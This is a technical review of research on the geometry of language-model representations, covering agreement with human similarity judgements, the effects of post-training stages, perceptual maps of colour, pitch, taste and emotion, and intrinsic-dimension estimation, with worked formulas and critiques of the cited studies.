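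A small model can therefore contain a human-like similarity structure that it can't use to answer a question. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of a model's vectors may be an approximate upper limit on the accuracy of its answers, though the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.01 higher than their vectors. Prompted answers depend on both how a model arranges concepts and how well it can carry out the task, so weakness in either can lower the score.

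This matters for studies that build a model's similarity space entirely from its answers. The largest is by Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, with 77 openly available models. They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which item is most similar to x: y or z?" An algorithm then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances reproduced the answers as well as possible. If D(i, j) is the squared distance between objects i and j, the probability that the model judges i closer to j than to k is

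p = f( D(i, k) − D(i, j) )

where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 1/2. If j and k are equally far from i, each answer is equally likely. The theory of such methods suggests that n objects in d dimensions need about n · d · log₂ n answers. Here that is 128 × 30 × 7, or about 26,900, and the researchers collected more to allow for noise.

The human space comes from the 4.7 million THINGS judgements. Studdiford and colleagues used a Procrustes comparison with shifting and scaling to fit each model's space to it, and computed

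R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (total squared spread of the human points)

An R² of 0.4 means that the fitted model space accounts for 40 per cent of the spread. The best models reached about 0.5. Even random points would score above zero, because a rotation in 30 dimensions can align chance resemblances. Two unrelated clouds of 128 points, each spread evenly over 30 dimensions, would score roughly 0.17. The chance score is lower for the human space, which is less evenly spread, but scores between 0.1 and 0.2 are still hard to tell from noise.

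The participants saw photographs while the models received words, but this difference probably matters less than it might seem. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements have much the same structure whether they come from images or from language, and that language-model representations accounted for those judgements best.

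### Which design choices go with agreement

Instruction-tuned models agreed with people much better (t = 5.11) than base models, which have had no post-training. Studdiford and colleagues also tested other model properties, first one at a time and then together in a regression that allowed for differences between model families.

| Property | Alone | Together with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | t = 5.11 | +0.13 |
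| Width of the residual stream | r = 0.54 | +0.048 |
| Width of the feed-forward part | r = 0.40 | +0.049 |
| Longest text the model accepts | r = 0.35 | +0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | not significant |
| Attention width | r = 0.30 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | not significant |
| Pretraining with images | not significant | −0.102 |

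The abstract states that the number of parameters has limited bearing on agreement, but on its own it has a correlation of 0.45. It only stops mattering when the regression also includes the model's dimensions, and these nearly determine it. In a standard transformer of width w, each layer has about 4w² weights in the attention part and 8w² in the feed-forward part, so a network with L layers has roughly

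12 L w²

parameters, apart from its vocabulary. With 12 layers and a width of 768, that is 85 million. Once width and depth are known, the parameter count adds little information. The regression therefore doesn't show that a larger model would agree with people no better than a smaller one.

The abstract also ranks attention-head width among the most important properties, although it was not significant in the joint regression. Head width is the length of the vectors each attention head works with, such as 64 when a residual stream of 768 numbers is divided among 12 heads. Engineers set this width before training, so it does not measure the shape of the representations. A model with wide heads may still spread its vectors over only a few directions. The same applies to the other widths in the table, so their correlations with agreement are not evidence that higher effective dimensionality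 makes a model more human-like.

The effect of instruction tuning is the most robust result, but its cause is uncertain. A base model that doesn't process the question correctly gives erratic answers, and a similarity space built from those answers will be poor even if the model's vectors are well arranged. In the OpenELM models, answers and vectors diverge widely. Agreement also correlated with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following (0.68), but slightly more with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (0.74), and MMLU, a test of broad knowledge (0.71). These results and the small gains in most of Linhardt and colleagues' vectors suggest that tuning often improves access to an existing similarity structure more than the structure itself.

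Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on written example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for instance on a mathematics problem. Studdiford and colleagues measured R² after each stage in the few models whose developers had released the intermediate versions.

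| Model | Base | Supervised | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | not available |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |

DPO raised agreement in all four models, though by only 0.01 in OLMo 7B. Supervised fine-tuning raised it in three and lowered it in Llama. RLVR produced the largest gain of any stage in Llama, hardly changed agreement in OLMo 13B, and undid most of the earlier improvement in OLMo 7B. With so few models, the averages by stage mean little, and there is no sign that any stage affects every model in the same way.

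### Sixty-six dimensions from a model's answers

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models the full THINGS task. According to Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts images, and the analysis used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements. Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional space to the answers with SPoSE, the method Hebart and colleagues used to produce their human vectors. Like the naive transform, SPoSE applies a softmax to the dot products of the objects' vectors, but it fits the vectors directly to the answers and allows no negative entries. A penalty on the sum of the entries pushes most of them towards zero, so each object has only a few positive values. Because the entries can't cancel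 one another, people can often name a dimension. The models' dimensions included one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns.

The models' spaces resembled the human one, and also resembled activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that the models trained on both images and text made choices closer to people's. But in Studdiford and colleagues' regression, which included few models pretrained with images, such pretraining was associated with lower agreement.

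The 66 dimensions describe the models' answers, not the activations that produced them, which may vary in hundreds of directions that don't affect the choice between a cat, a dog and a candelabra. A good match on THINGS also doesn't show that a model has every part of a human concept, because random triplets mostly test broad categories, and a model can do well on those without knowing what velvet feels like. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models and people on about 4,442 words. They found human-like structure in features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not in those that do.

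### Categories, typicality and compression

People agree on what counts as a bird and on which birds are typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 models match both kinds of judgement, using three classic psychology studies from 1973, 1975 and 1978. Together, the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with human ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

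For the categories, they grouped the items' vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places every item in the cluster with the nearest centre. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for identical ones. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

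The models matched human typicality ratings much less well. Shani and colleagues took the cosine between the vectors for an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with those ratings. With the input vectors, BERT reached 0.38, but most decoders, the kind of model behind current chatbots, stayed below 0.15. The correlations were weaker still at the layers that best separated the categories, so a layer can evidently group birds together without placing the most typical ones nearest to "bird".

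The low figures do not prove that decoders fail to represent typicality. The test assumes that the vector for the word "bird" is close to that of a typical bird, but the word also occurs in contexts that have little to do with typical birds. Comparing each item with the average of its category's members would be closer to prototype theory. Dominant coordinates can also distort the cosine similarities.

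The paper's main claim is that language models compress concepts more than people do. Shani and colleagues score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from its group's centre)

The first term is the information, in bits, that the group gives about which item it is:

I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

where n is the number of items and n_c the number in group c. Eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit. One big group gives 0 bits, and eight groups of one give 3. A low L therefore means a grouping with few bits and tight groups. With β = 1, k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

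This conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison favours k-means. Human categories are only lists of items, so their spread has to be measured with a model's vectors, and k-means looks for the clusters with the least spread among those same vectors. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for an average squared distance of 0.25 from the cluster mean. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, the average is 25. Both groupings take one bit, so k-means scores much better, but only because the human grouping doesn't fit this particular space. In a space built from human judgements, the ranking could be reversed.

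The choice of β = 1 is also arbitrary, because the two terms of L are in different units, bits and squared distance. Doubling every vector quadruples the second term but doesn't change the first, so scores for different models can be compared only if their vectors are on a common scale. L had no clear relation to MMLU performance either (r = −0.20). The results on categories and typicality don't depend on L and are the more useful part of the study.

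Shani and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B through 57 checkpoints saved during pretraining. The match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the best-matching layer moved from layer 29 to 23. Effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors spread over, also changed quickly at first and then slowly. This is rare evidence on geometry and human agreement from the same series of models, but the similar timing does not show that the two are connected.

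### What post-training does to the geometry

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank over a model's whole training. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal direction i, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Effective rank, like effective dimensionality, equals the number of directions when the variance is spread evenly across them, but it gives more weight to directions with little variance. A cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 has an effective dimensionality of 2 and an effective rank of 2.38.

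During pretraining, the effective rank of OLMo-2 and Pythia models collapsed, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The Pythia models learned short word sequences from the training text as effective rank grew. Most of the improvement on a test of factual questions came during the second fall. For post-training, Li and colleagues followed only the Tülu 3.1 models, which start from Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell during RLVR.

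The fall coincided with less varied output. After RLVR, the model solved competition mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts more often than it had before, but less often when given 256 attempts. Li and colleagues propose that RLVR concentrates the representations along directions that lead to reward. They describe their findings as mainly correlational, and results from one series of models can't distinguish the effect of the training method from that of its data.

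A change in effective rank is also weak evidence about which words lie close together, because representations can spread out or contract while each word keeps the same neighbours. The largest directions don't contain all the useful information either. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions changed only slightly, from 0.838 to 0.849. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 0.225, which is about chance.

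Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, asked which directions move. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of two faults, repeating itself and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault they selected the feed-forward units that best predict it (26 and 92 units) and found the main directions in which these units vary. They compared the directions before and after training with

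overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the k columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old and new subspaces. Identical subspaces give 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Two planes that share one line and are tilted by 60 degrees give (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

After supervised fine-tuning, the overlap with the base model averaged 0.745, with a mean angle of 25 degrees. After DPO, it averaged 0.939, with a mean angle of 8 degrees. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not return the directions to those of the base model, and the angles were then 29 to 36 degrees. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a model's geometry, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry.

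The controlled runs support this for DPO but did not include reinforcement learning. Some of the difference may also come from the method itself, because the DPO loss measures each change in probability against the starting model and so discourages large departures from it. The subspaces concern only two faults and could rotate without changing whether "cat" lies closer to "rat" or to "meow".

Context can change a model's representations almost as much as instruction tuning does. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model represent the surprise of an incoming token and the uncertainty about the next one. The two versions used nearly perpendicular directions. But when they kept the tuned model and chat format fixed and replaced only the model's own earlier replies with another model's, the directions before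 and after the replacement were almost as far apart. A researcher who compares bare words in a base model with words in a tuned model's chat template could therefore mistake an effect of context for a result of training.

None of these three studies of post-training measured agreement with people, but Li and colleagues' results on effective rank can be compared with Studdiford and colleagues' results on agreement with human similarity judgements. Both cover models that start from Llama 3.1 8B and go through the same three stages. Effective rank rose in the first two stages and fell in the third, while agreement fell in the first and rose in the next two, so they moved in the same direction only during DPO, the second stage. This comparison doesn't support the idea that a wider or narrower spread of directions makes a language model's similarity judgements more human-like. It can't rule out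 a relationship either, because it covers only one family of models, and effective rank was measured from activations on web text while agreement was measured from answers to questions. A direct test would compute effective rank and choice accuracy from the same word vectors after every stage, with the same text in front of each word.

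## Maps of colour, pitch, taste and emotion inside language models

In some domains, people's similarity judgements have a well-known shape. Colours form a circle, because violet looks closer to red than to green, although its wavelength is nearer to green's. Musical tones form a spiral, on which pitch rises steadily and each note lies above the same note an octave lower. Emotions vary mainly along two axes, valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (agitated or calm). A language model trained only on text gets no images or sounds, so finding these shapes among its vectors would suggest that text contains a good deal of information about how things look, sound and feel.

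Early tests used the models' answers instead of their vectors. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six domains and reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral. But a model can produce such ratings from what it has read about colour wheels and octaves, without arranging its own vectors in the same way.

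### Drawing a map from a table

The classical version of multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of dissimilarities into a map in three steps:

1. Square every dissimilarity d(i, j).
2. Centre the squares and halve them with the sign reversed: b(i, j) = −½ [d(i, j)² − mean of row i − mean of column j + overall mean]. If the dissimilarities are ordinary distances, b(i, j) is the dot product of the positions of i and j, measured from the centre of the cloud.
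3. Find the eigenvectors of the table b. The coordinates on each axis of the map are the entries of one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue.

A flat map keeps only the two dimensions with the largest eigenvalues. Suppose people judge sweet, sour, salty and bitter to be equally different, with a dissimilarity of 1 for each of the six pairs. Four points need three dimensions to be equally far apart, as the corners of a tetrahedron are. The three dimensions have equal eigenvalues, so a flat map loses a third of the variance. One such map is a square with diagonals of 1 and sides of 0.71, which wrongly makes four of the pairs look more alike than the other two.

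Researchers measure this distortion with stress, which in its simplest form is

stress = √( Σ (map distance − dissimilarity)² / Σ (map distance)² )

A perfect map scores 0 and the square scores 0.29. Nonmetric MDS is less strict and fits only the order of the pairs, from most to least alike. Either kind of map can be rotated or reflected without changing the fit, so its horizontal axis has no meaning until someone compares it with something else.

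### Four domains, layer by layer

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, mapped colour, pitch, taste and emotion using vectors from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt was a short phrase about a colour given by its hex code, a musical tone given by its frequency in hertz, a named taste, or a person feeling a named emotion. They took the last token's vector at every layer and computed the dissimilarities between the stimuli in each domain. The human data for colour, pitch and taste came from the collection that Marjieh and colleagues had used. Singh and Chopra used RSA to compare the model and human dissimilarities, and Procrustes analysis to compare the maps.

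The human-like structure was weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle and weaker again towards the end. But the emotion map varied less across layers than the others, and in Qwen the match for colour fell and then recovered in the late layers. Taste matched the human map well by Procrustes but poorly by RSA.

The prompts may partly explain the weak start. Every tone prompt ends in "Hz", so before the first layer the last token has nearly the same vector for all tones, and any difference has to come through attention. A colour prompt ends in the last characters of the hex code, which mostly give the amount of blue. The emotion prompts end in the emotion word, so their last-token vectors already differ before the first layer, which could be why the emotion map is steadier.

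The difference between the two scores helps explain the mixed result for taste. Procrustes analysis minimises squared errors, so a few widely separated stimuli can dominate it. If a map puts the bitter tastes far from all the others, as people do, it will fit well even if the others are in the wrong order. Rank-based RSA counts every pair of stimuli equally, so those errors would lower its score.

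Procrustes scores are also generous when there are few stimuli. For two unrelated flat maps of n points, with the points spread evenly in all directions, the best rotation and rescaling will on average make one account for

1.5 / (n − 1)

of the other's variance. That is 17 per cent for ten stimuli and 38 per cent for five, but only 3 per cent for 50. Choosing the best of about 30 layers pushes the chance score higher still. A fair test would shuffle the stimulus labels many times, pick the best layer each time, and compare the real score with the results.

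In other checks, reported in their appendix, Singh and Chopra redrew the maps with Isomap, which measures distances along a neighbour graph, and in some cases in three dimensions. They also computed confidence intervals by resampling the stimuli 1,000 times with replacement. Each sample usually repeats some stimuli, and the dissimilarity between a stimulus and its copy is zero in both the human and the model table. These pairs raise the RSA scores, especially in small sets, unless they are excluded.

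The human emotion map needs separate caution because it is based on ratings of individual words rather than similarity judgements. People rated each word's valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the feeling makes a person feel), and Singh and Chopra converted the ratings into cosine distances without centring them. On a scale from 1 to 9, a word rated 2 on all three and a word rated 8 on all three have a cosine distance of zero, even though their ratings are near opposite ends of the scale. Centring the ratings first would avoid this.

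In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) compare each layer's map directly with the valence and arousal ratings of 17 emotions. In both models, the emotions formed a V, with neutral ones near the point and pleasant and unpleasant ones along the two arms, much like the human layout.

### How much of the order is already in the text

None of the checks in that appendix shows whether a model's results reflect knowledge of colour or sound, or only the order of the symbols in the prompt. The hex code #9B081A, for example, specifies 155 units of red, 8 of green and 26 of blue. Simple arithmetic on such codes produces a rough colour map, so a model that only decoded the digits would appear to represent which colours look alike.

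Frequencies raise the same problem. Language models space the vectors of plain numbers roughly logarithmically, and perceived pitch is also roughly logarithmic in frequency, so an ordinary number line could be mistaken for a pitch scale. But numbers alone would not put middle C (261.63 Hz) closer to the C an octave higher (523.25 Hz) than to the B just below that higher C (493.88 Hz). The table lists what the text might supply in each domain and how to test for it.

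| Domain | Varying part of the prompt | Order the text may supply | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | hex code | amounts of red, green and blue | colour names instead of codes |
| Pitch | frequency | size of the number | the same numbers as lengths or prices; octave pairs |
| Taste | name of a substance or mixture | shared words, as in "quinine" and "quinine-sugar" | names with no words in common |
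| Emotion | emotion word | the company the word keeps in text | stories that never name the emotion |

The appendix contains no such control for pitch or taste. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", to compare six models' vectors with CIE-LAB. This colour space has one coordinate for lightness and two for hue and saturation, and its distances approximate perceived differences. The paper's main score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two similarity tables after centring them. It is 1 for a perfect match, and shuffled colours scored close to 0.

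The match was weak. On human descriptions, CKA stayed between 0 and about 0.2, peaking in the first seven layers and then falling by about 80 per cent. The scores were low partly because the sample was large, as CKA tends to be higher for small sets. When Loyola and colleagues reduced the English set to 122 descriptions, the five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and ended at 0.08 to 0.17.

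In three of those five models, the peak came at the input, before any layer had processed the text, where the vector for a description is the average of its tokens' vectors. "Dark green" lies near "light green" there because both contain "green", and the colours are also similar, since people call both green. Descriptions with a basic colour word reached 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues conclude that explicit colour words preserve perceptual structure, but shared words could account for much of the difference. A stricter test would compare only descriptions with no word in common.

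The early peak differs from Singh and Chopra's middle-layer peak, probably in part because Loyola and colleagues averaged over all tokens. They report that last-token vectors gave unstable results in this kind of model, which is a reason to be cautious about maps that depend on the last token.

Models can hold information about colour even when the match is weak. A linear classifier on the vectors of layer 6 in Mistral-7B separated warm from cool colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy, but hue accounts for too little of the distance between vectors to shape the map.

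*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tried to predict the dimensions behind human similarity judgements from language models' representations of concepts. Dimensions such as "animal-related" and "food-related" were easy to predict, texture and shape were hard, and colour was the hardest. This suggests that a model can place the word "red" near "orange" without grouping objects by colour, such as a lobster with a strawberry.

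### Rocks and vision-language models

Models that accept images can be shown the stimuli themselves instead of codes or names. *Beyond Color Geometry*, a 2026 study of colour in vision models, describes a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP came closest to the fine structure of human colour similarity. The most detailed test of a whole perceptual space is *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), which used 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories. The researchers had vision-language models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ordinary image classifiers, they used the distances between the networks' vectors instead.

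The researchers then used nonmetric MDS to build an eight-dimensional map for each model, because earlier work had described human judgements of the same rocks with eight dimensions. They fitted each map to the human one by rotating it, shifting it and rescaling its dimensions, then correlated the two maps along each dimension. With 360 points, unrelated maps would share only about 2 per cent of their variance, so chance contributes far less to the match here than in a two-dimensional map of ten tastes.

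They also tested whether the maps predict behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. The Generalized Context Model, which Nosofsky introduced along with his dimension weights, assumes that people compare a new rock i with every remembered example j. The similarity of the two falls with their distance d on the map:

s(i, j) = exp(−c · d(i, j))

People are more likely to choose a category when its examples have a higher total similarity to the rock. Only three constants are fitted to people's answers: one for guessing, one for how decisively people choose, and c. The last column gives the share of variance in people's choices that the model explains.

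| Source of the map | Lightness | Red–green hue | Average of eight dimensions | Choices explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

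Most of the models did poorly on hue, partly because of how their ratings were mapped. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight before fitting it to the human space, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The smaller map had left out information about hue that was present in the model's ratings.

The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the map from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models provide a cleaner version of human perception, and the human ratings were indeed sparse, with only one or two for most pairs. Alternatively, the models may have recognised some of the rocks. People learned geological categories, so a model that rated two pieces of granite as alike because both are granite would produce a map that suits the sorting task. This might also be why Qwen, whose map most closely resembles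 the human one, predicts the choices worse than GPT-4o and Llama do. Weighting the dimensions and adding five more rated properties of the rocks narrowed the differences. The human map then explained 92.1 per cent, GPT-4o's 92.7 and ResNet-50's 84.0.

These maps, like those of Marjieh and colleagues, come from similarity ratings. The models that gave the ratings saw both images at once, whereas CLIP and ResNet-50 represented each image separately. The lower scores of CLIP and ResNet-50 may therefore reflect the method as much as the networks. We also can't tell from the ratings where in a vision-language model the human-like structure arises.

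### Emotion geometry before and after post-training

The emotion map is the only one of the four that researchers have followed closely through post-training. An earlier replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), found the valence and arousal axes in Gemma 2 27B before any instruction tuning. The map can therefore exist without post-training, but post-training could still change it.

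In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 21 emotions, he averaged the last-token vectors of several short passages about someone feeling that emotion, then subtracted the mean over all emotions. He computed the cosine between each pair of emotion vectors and correlated the base model's cosines with those of the tuned model. The correlation was between 0.918 and 0.985 for five of the six models, and 0.190 for Gemma 3 1B.

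Jeong proposes that post-training reshapes emotion geometry only where the base model has not yet organised it, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on one model, Gemma. The evidence from that model is also doubtful. In the base version, the vectors of unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, and its table correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model's, so the table may be mostly noise. Its activations also became numerically unstable in the deeper layers at the precision he used. He compared the two versions at different layers, 9 before tuning and 15 after, because those were where each version's emotions were most distinct. Standardising the vectors and comparing the same layers at higher precision would show whether tuning had created a geometry or only made an existing one measurable.

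How researchers extract the vectors can matter more than tuning does. Jeong took vectors from stories that the models generated and from passages given to them, and the two resulting tables for the same model correlated at only 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Keeman (2026) found a different pattern in *Whether, Not Which*, which tested whether a model groups texts by emotion when no emotion word appears. He used 80 texts with explicit emotion words and 96 short scenes without them, such as a table set for two beside a small urn, covering eight emotions in all. He computed the silhouette coefficient for the texts grouped by emotion, and again for the texts grouped by whether they contained emotion words. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tight, well-separated groups.

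| Model | By emotion, base → tuned | By type of text, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

Tuning sharpened the grouping by emotion in the larger Llama model and weakened it in Gemma. Keeman found the same pattern with a second measure, the average cosine between texts of the same emotion minus the average between texts of different emotions. Each pair matched a text that had emotion words with one that had none. The difference rose to 0.107 in Llama 3 8B, from a starting value listed as 0.011 in one of the paper's tables and 0.001 in another. In Gemma it fell from 0.015 to −0.002.

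All the silhouettes are close to zero, so the groups overlap heavily. Keeman calls this part of the study exploratory, and none of his 48 tests of whether an emotion holds together across different topics remained significant after correction for multiple tests. He also measured each model at a different layer, the one where a classifier recognised emotions best. For the texts with emotion words, that was layer 18 in base Llama 3 8B and layer 32 in the tuned version, but layer 33 in base Gemma and layer 22 in the tuned one. If he used these layers for the geometry too, the sharper map came from the later layer in both families, and depth rather than tuning could explain the opposite results.

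The largest test covers the same Gemma model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) measured 171 emotions in base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. For each emotion, Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories and averaged each model's vectors over them at two thirds of the model's depth. He also removed the main directions in which emotionally neutral dialogues vary. The table shows how the first two principal axes correlate with human ratings of 45 of the emotions.

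| Gemma 2 | First axis with valence, base → tuned | Second axis with arousal, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 → 0.764 | 0.499 → 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715 → 0.777 | 0.577 → 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 → 0.772 | 0.668 → 0.578 |

Before collecting the data, Hollowell decided to disregard differences in correlation below 0.15, and no change reached that threshold. But the changes went in the same direction at all three model sizes, with valence matching human ratings slightly better after tuning and arousal slightly worse. In the 9B model, the full table of similarities between emotions before tuning correlated with the table after tuning at above 0.99, on average, in the early, middle and late layers.

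This does not strictly contradict Keeman's result for Gemma. Averaging over 1,200 stories measures where an emotion's centre lies, while silhouette scores also depend on how widely single texts scatter around it. Tuning could leave the centres in place and still increase the scatter. Keeman also asked the model to name the emotion and took the vector from the point where the answer would begin, so the vectors may reflect changes in how the model prepares an answer. Hollowell's evidence on how the emotions are arranged is much stronger.

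Part of that arrangement comes directly from the stories' vocabulary. When Hollowell built the emotion vectors from the models' input word vectors alone, without running any layers, the correlation with valence was 0.48 to 0.51. The correlation with arousal was only 0.12 to 0.18, which is not significant. The layers therefore add relatively little to the match with valence but supply most of the match with arousal.

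## How intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it, even if the cloud is curved. Researchers estimate this number from the data, whereas they choose to keep two dimensions when they make a flat map of colours or emotions. Rolling a dotted sheet of paper into a loose scroll spreads the dots over three straight directions, but two numbers, the position along the sheet and the position across it, still locate any dot, so the scroll's intrinsic dimension is 2.

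The estimated dimension of the dots on the scroll depends on the distance at which it is measured. At distances smaller than the thickness of the paper, the estimate is 3 because the ink also varies in depth. At distances larger than the gap between two turns of the scroll, a dot's neighbours include dots on the next turn, so the cloud looks three-dimensional again. Only distances in between give an estimate of 2. Estimates for neural networks have the same difficulty, because noise affects them at short distances and curvature affects them at long ones.

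### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It assumes that the points are evenly spread in this small region. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, and the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₁ of the centre is therefore (r₁/r₂)^d. For the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, this means

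P(μ > x) = x^(−d), for x ≥ 1

In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a point's nearest neighbour is usually almost as far away as its second nearest. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d) in d dimensions, which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.07 for d = 10 and 1.02 for d = 30.

The probability density of μ is d·μ^(−d−1), so the log-likelihood of N observed ratios is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives the estimate

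d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

Four points with ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.02 have logarithms of 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.020. These add up to 0.346, so the estimated dimension is 4/0.346, or about 11.6. Leaving out the point with the ratio of 1.20 would raise the estimate to 18.3, which is why researchers use thousands of points.

The maximum likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel uses k neighbours of each point instead of two:

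d(x) = (k − 1) / Σ ln(r_k / r_i), summed over i = 1, …, k − 1

It then averages the results over all points. GRIDE, a newer method, again compares only two distances, but to more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th. Researchers vary how distant these neighbours are and look for a range where the estimate is stable. Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise, but it requires the points to be evenly spread over a larger region.

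All these methods underestimate high dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested TwoNN and maximum likelihood on samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both gave estimates below the true dimension, and the gap grew drastically as the dimension rose. Researchers therefore usually treat the estimates as lower bounds and pay more attention to how they change from layer to layer.

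### An early peak, then compression

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the layer profile for large transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. Earlier work had found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of convolutional image classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues applied TwoNN to two families of transformers trained without labels. ESM-2 predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT predicts the pixels of an image one after another. At every layer, they averaged the token vectors for each protein or image.

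| Family | Parameters | First peak | After the peak | Towards the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | 35 million, 650 million, 3 billion | about 20, 25, 32 | 5 to 7 | rises again |
| iGPT (images) | 76 million, 455 million, 1.4 billion | about 25, 28, 32 | about 22 | second, lower peak in the two larger models |

Intrinsic dimension peaked higher in larger models, but after the peak it was similar at every model size. In copies of the models saved during training, the peak appeared before the compression.

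To see what happens to similarity along the way, the team measured neighbourhood overlap, the share of a point's k nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its k nearest in another:

overlap = (1/N) Σ (number of shared neighbours of point i) / k

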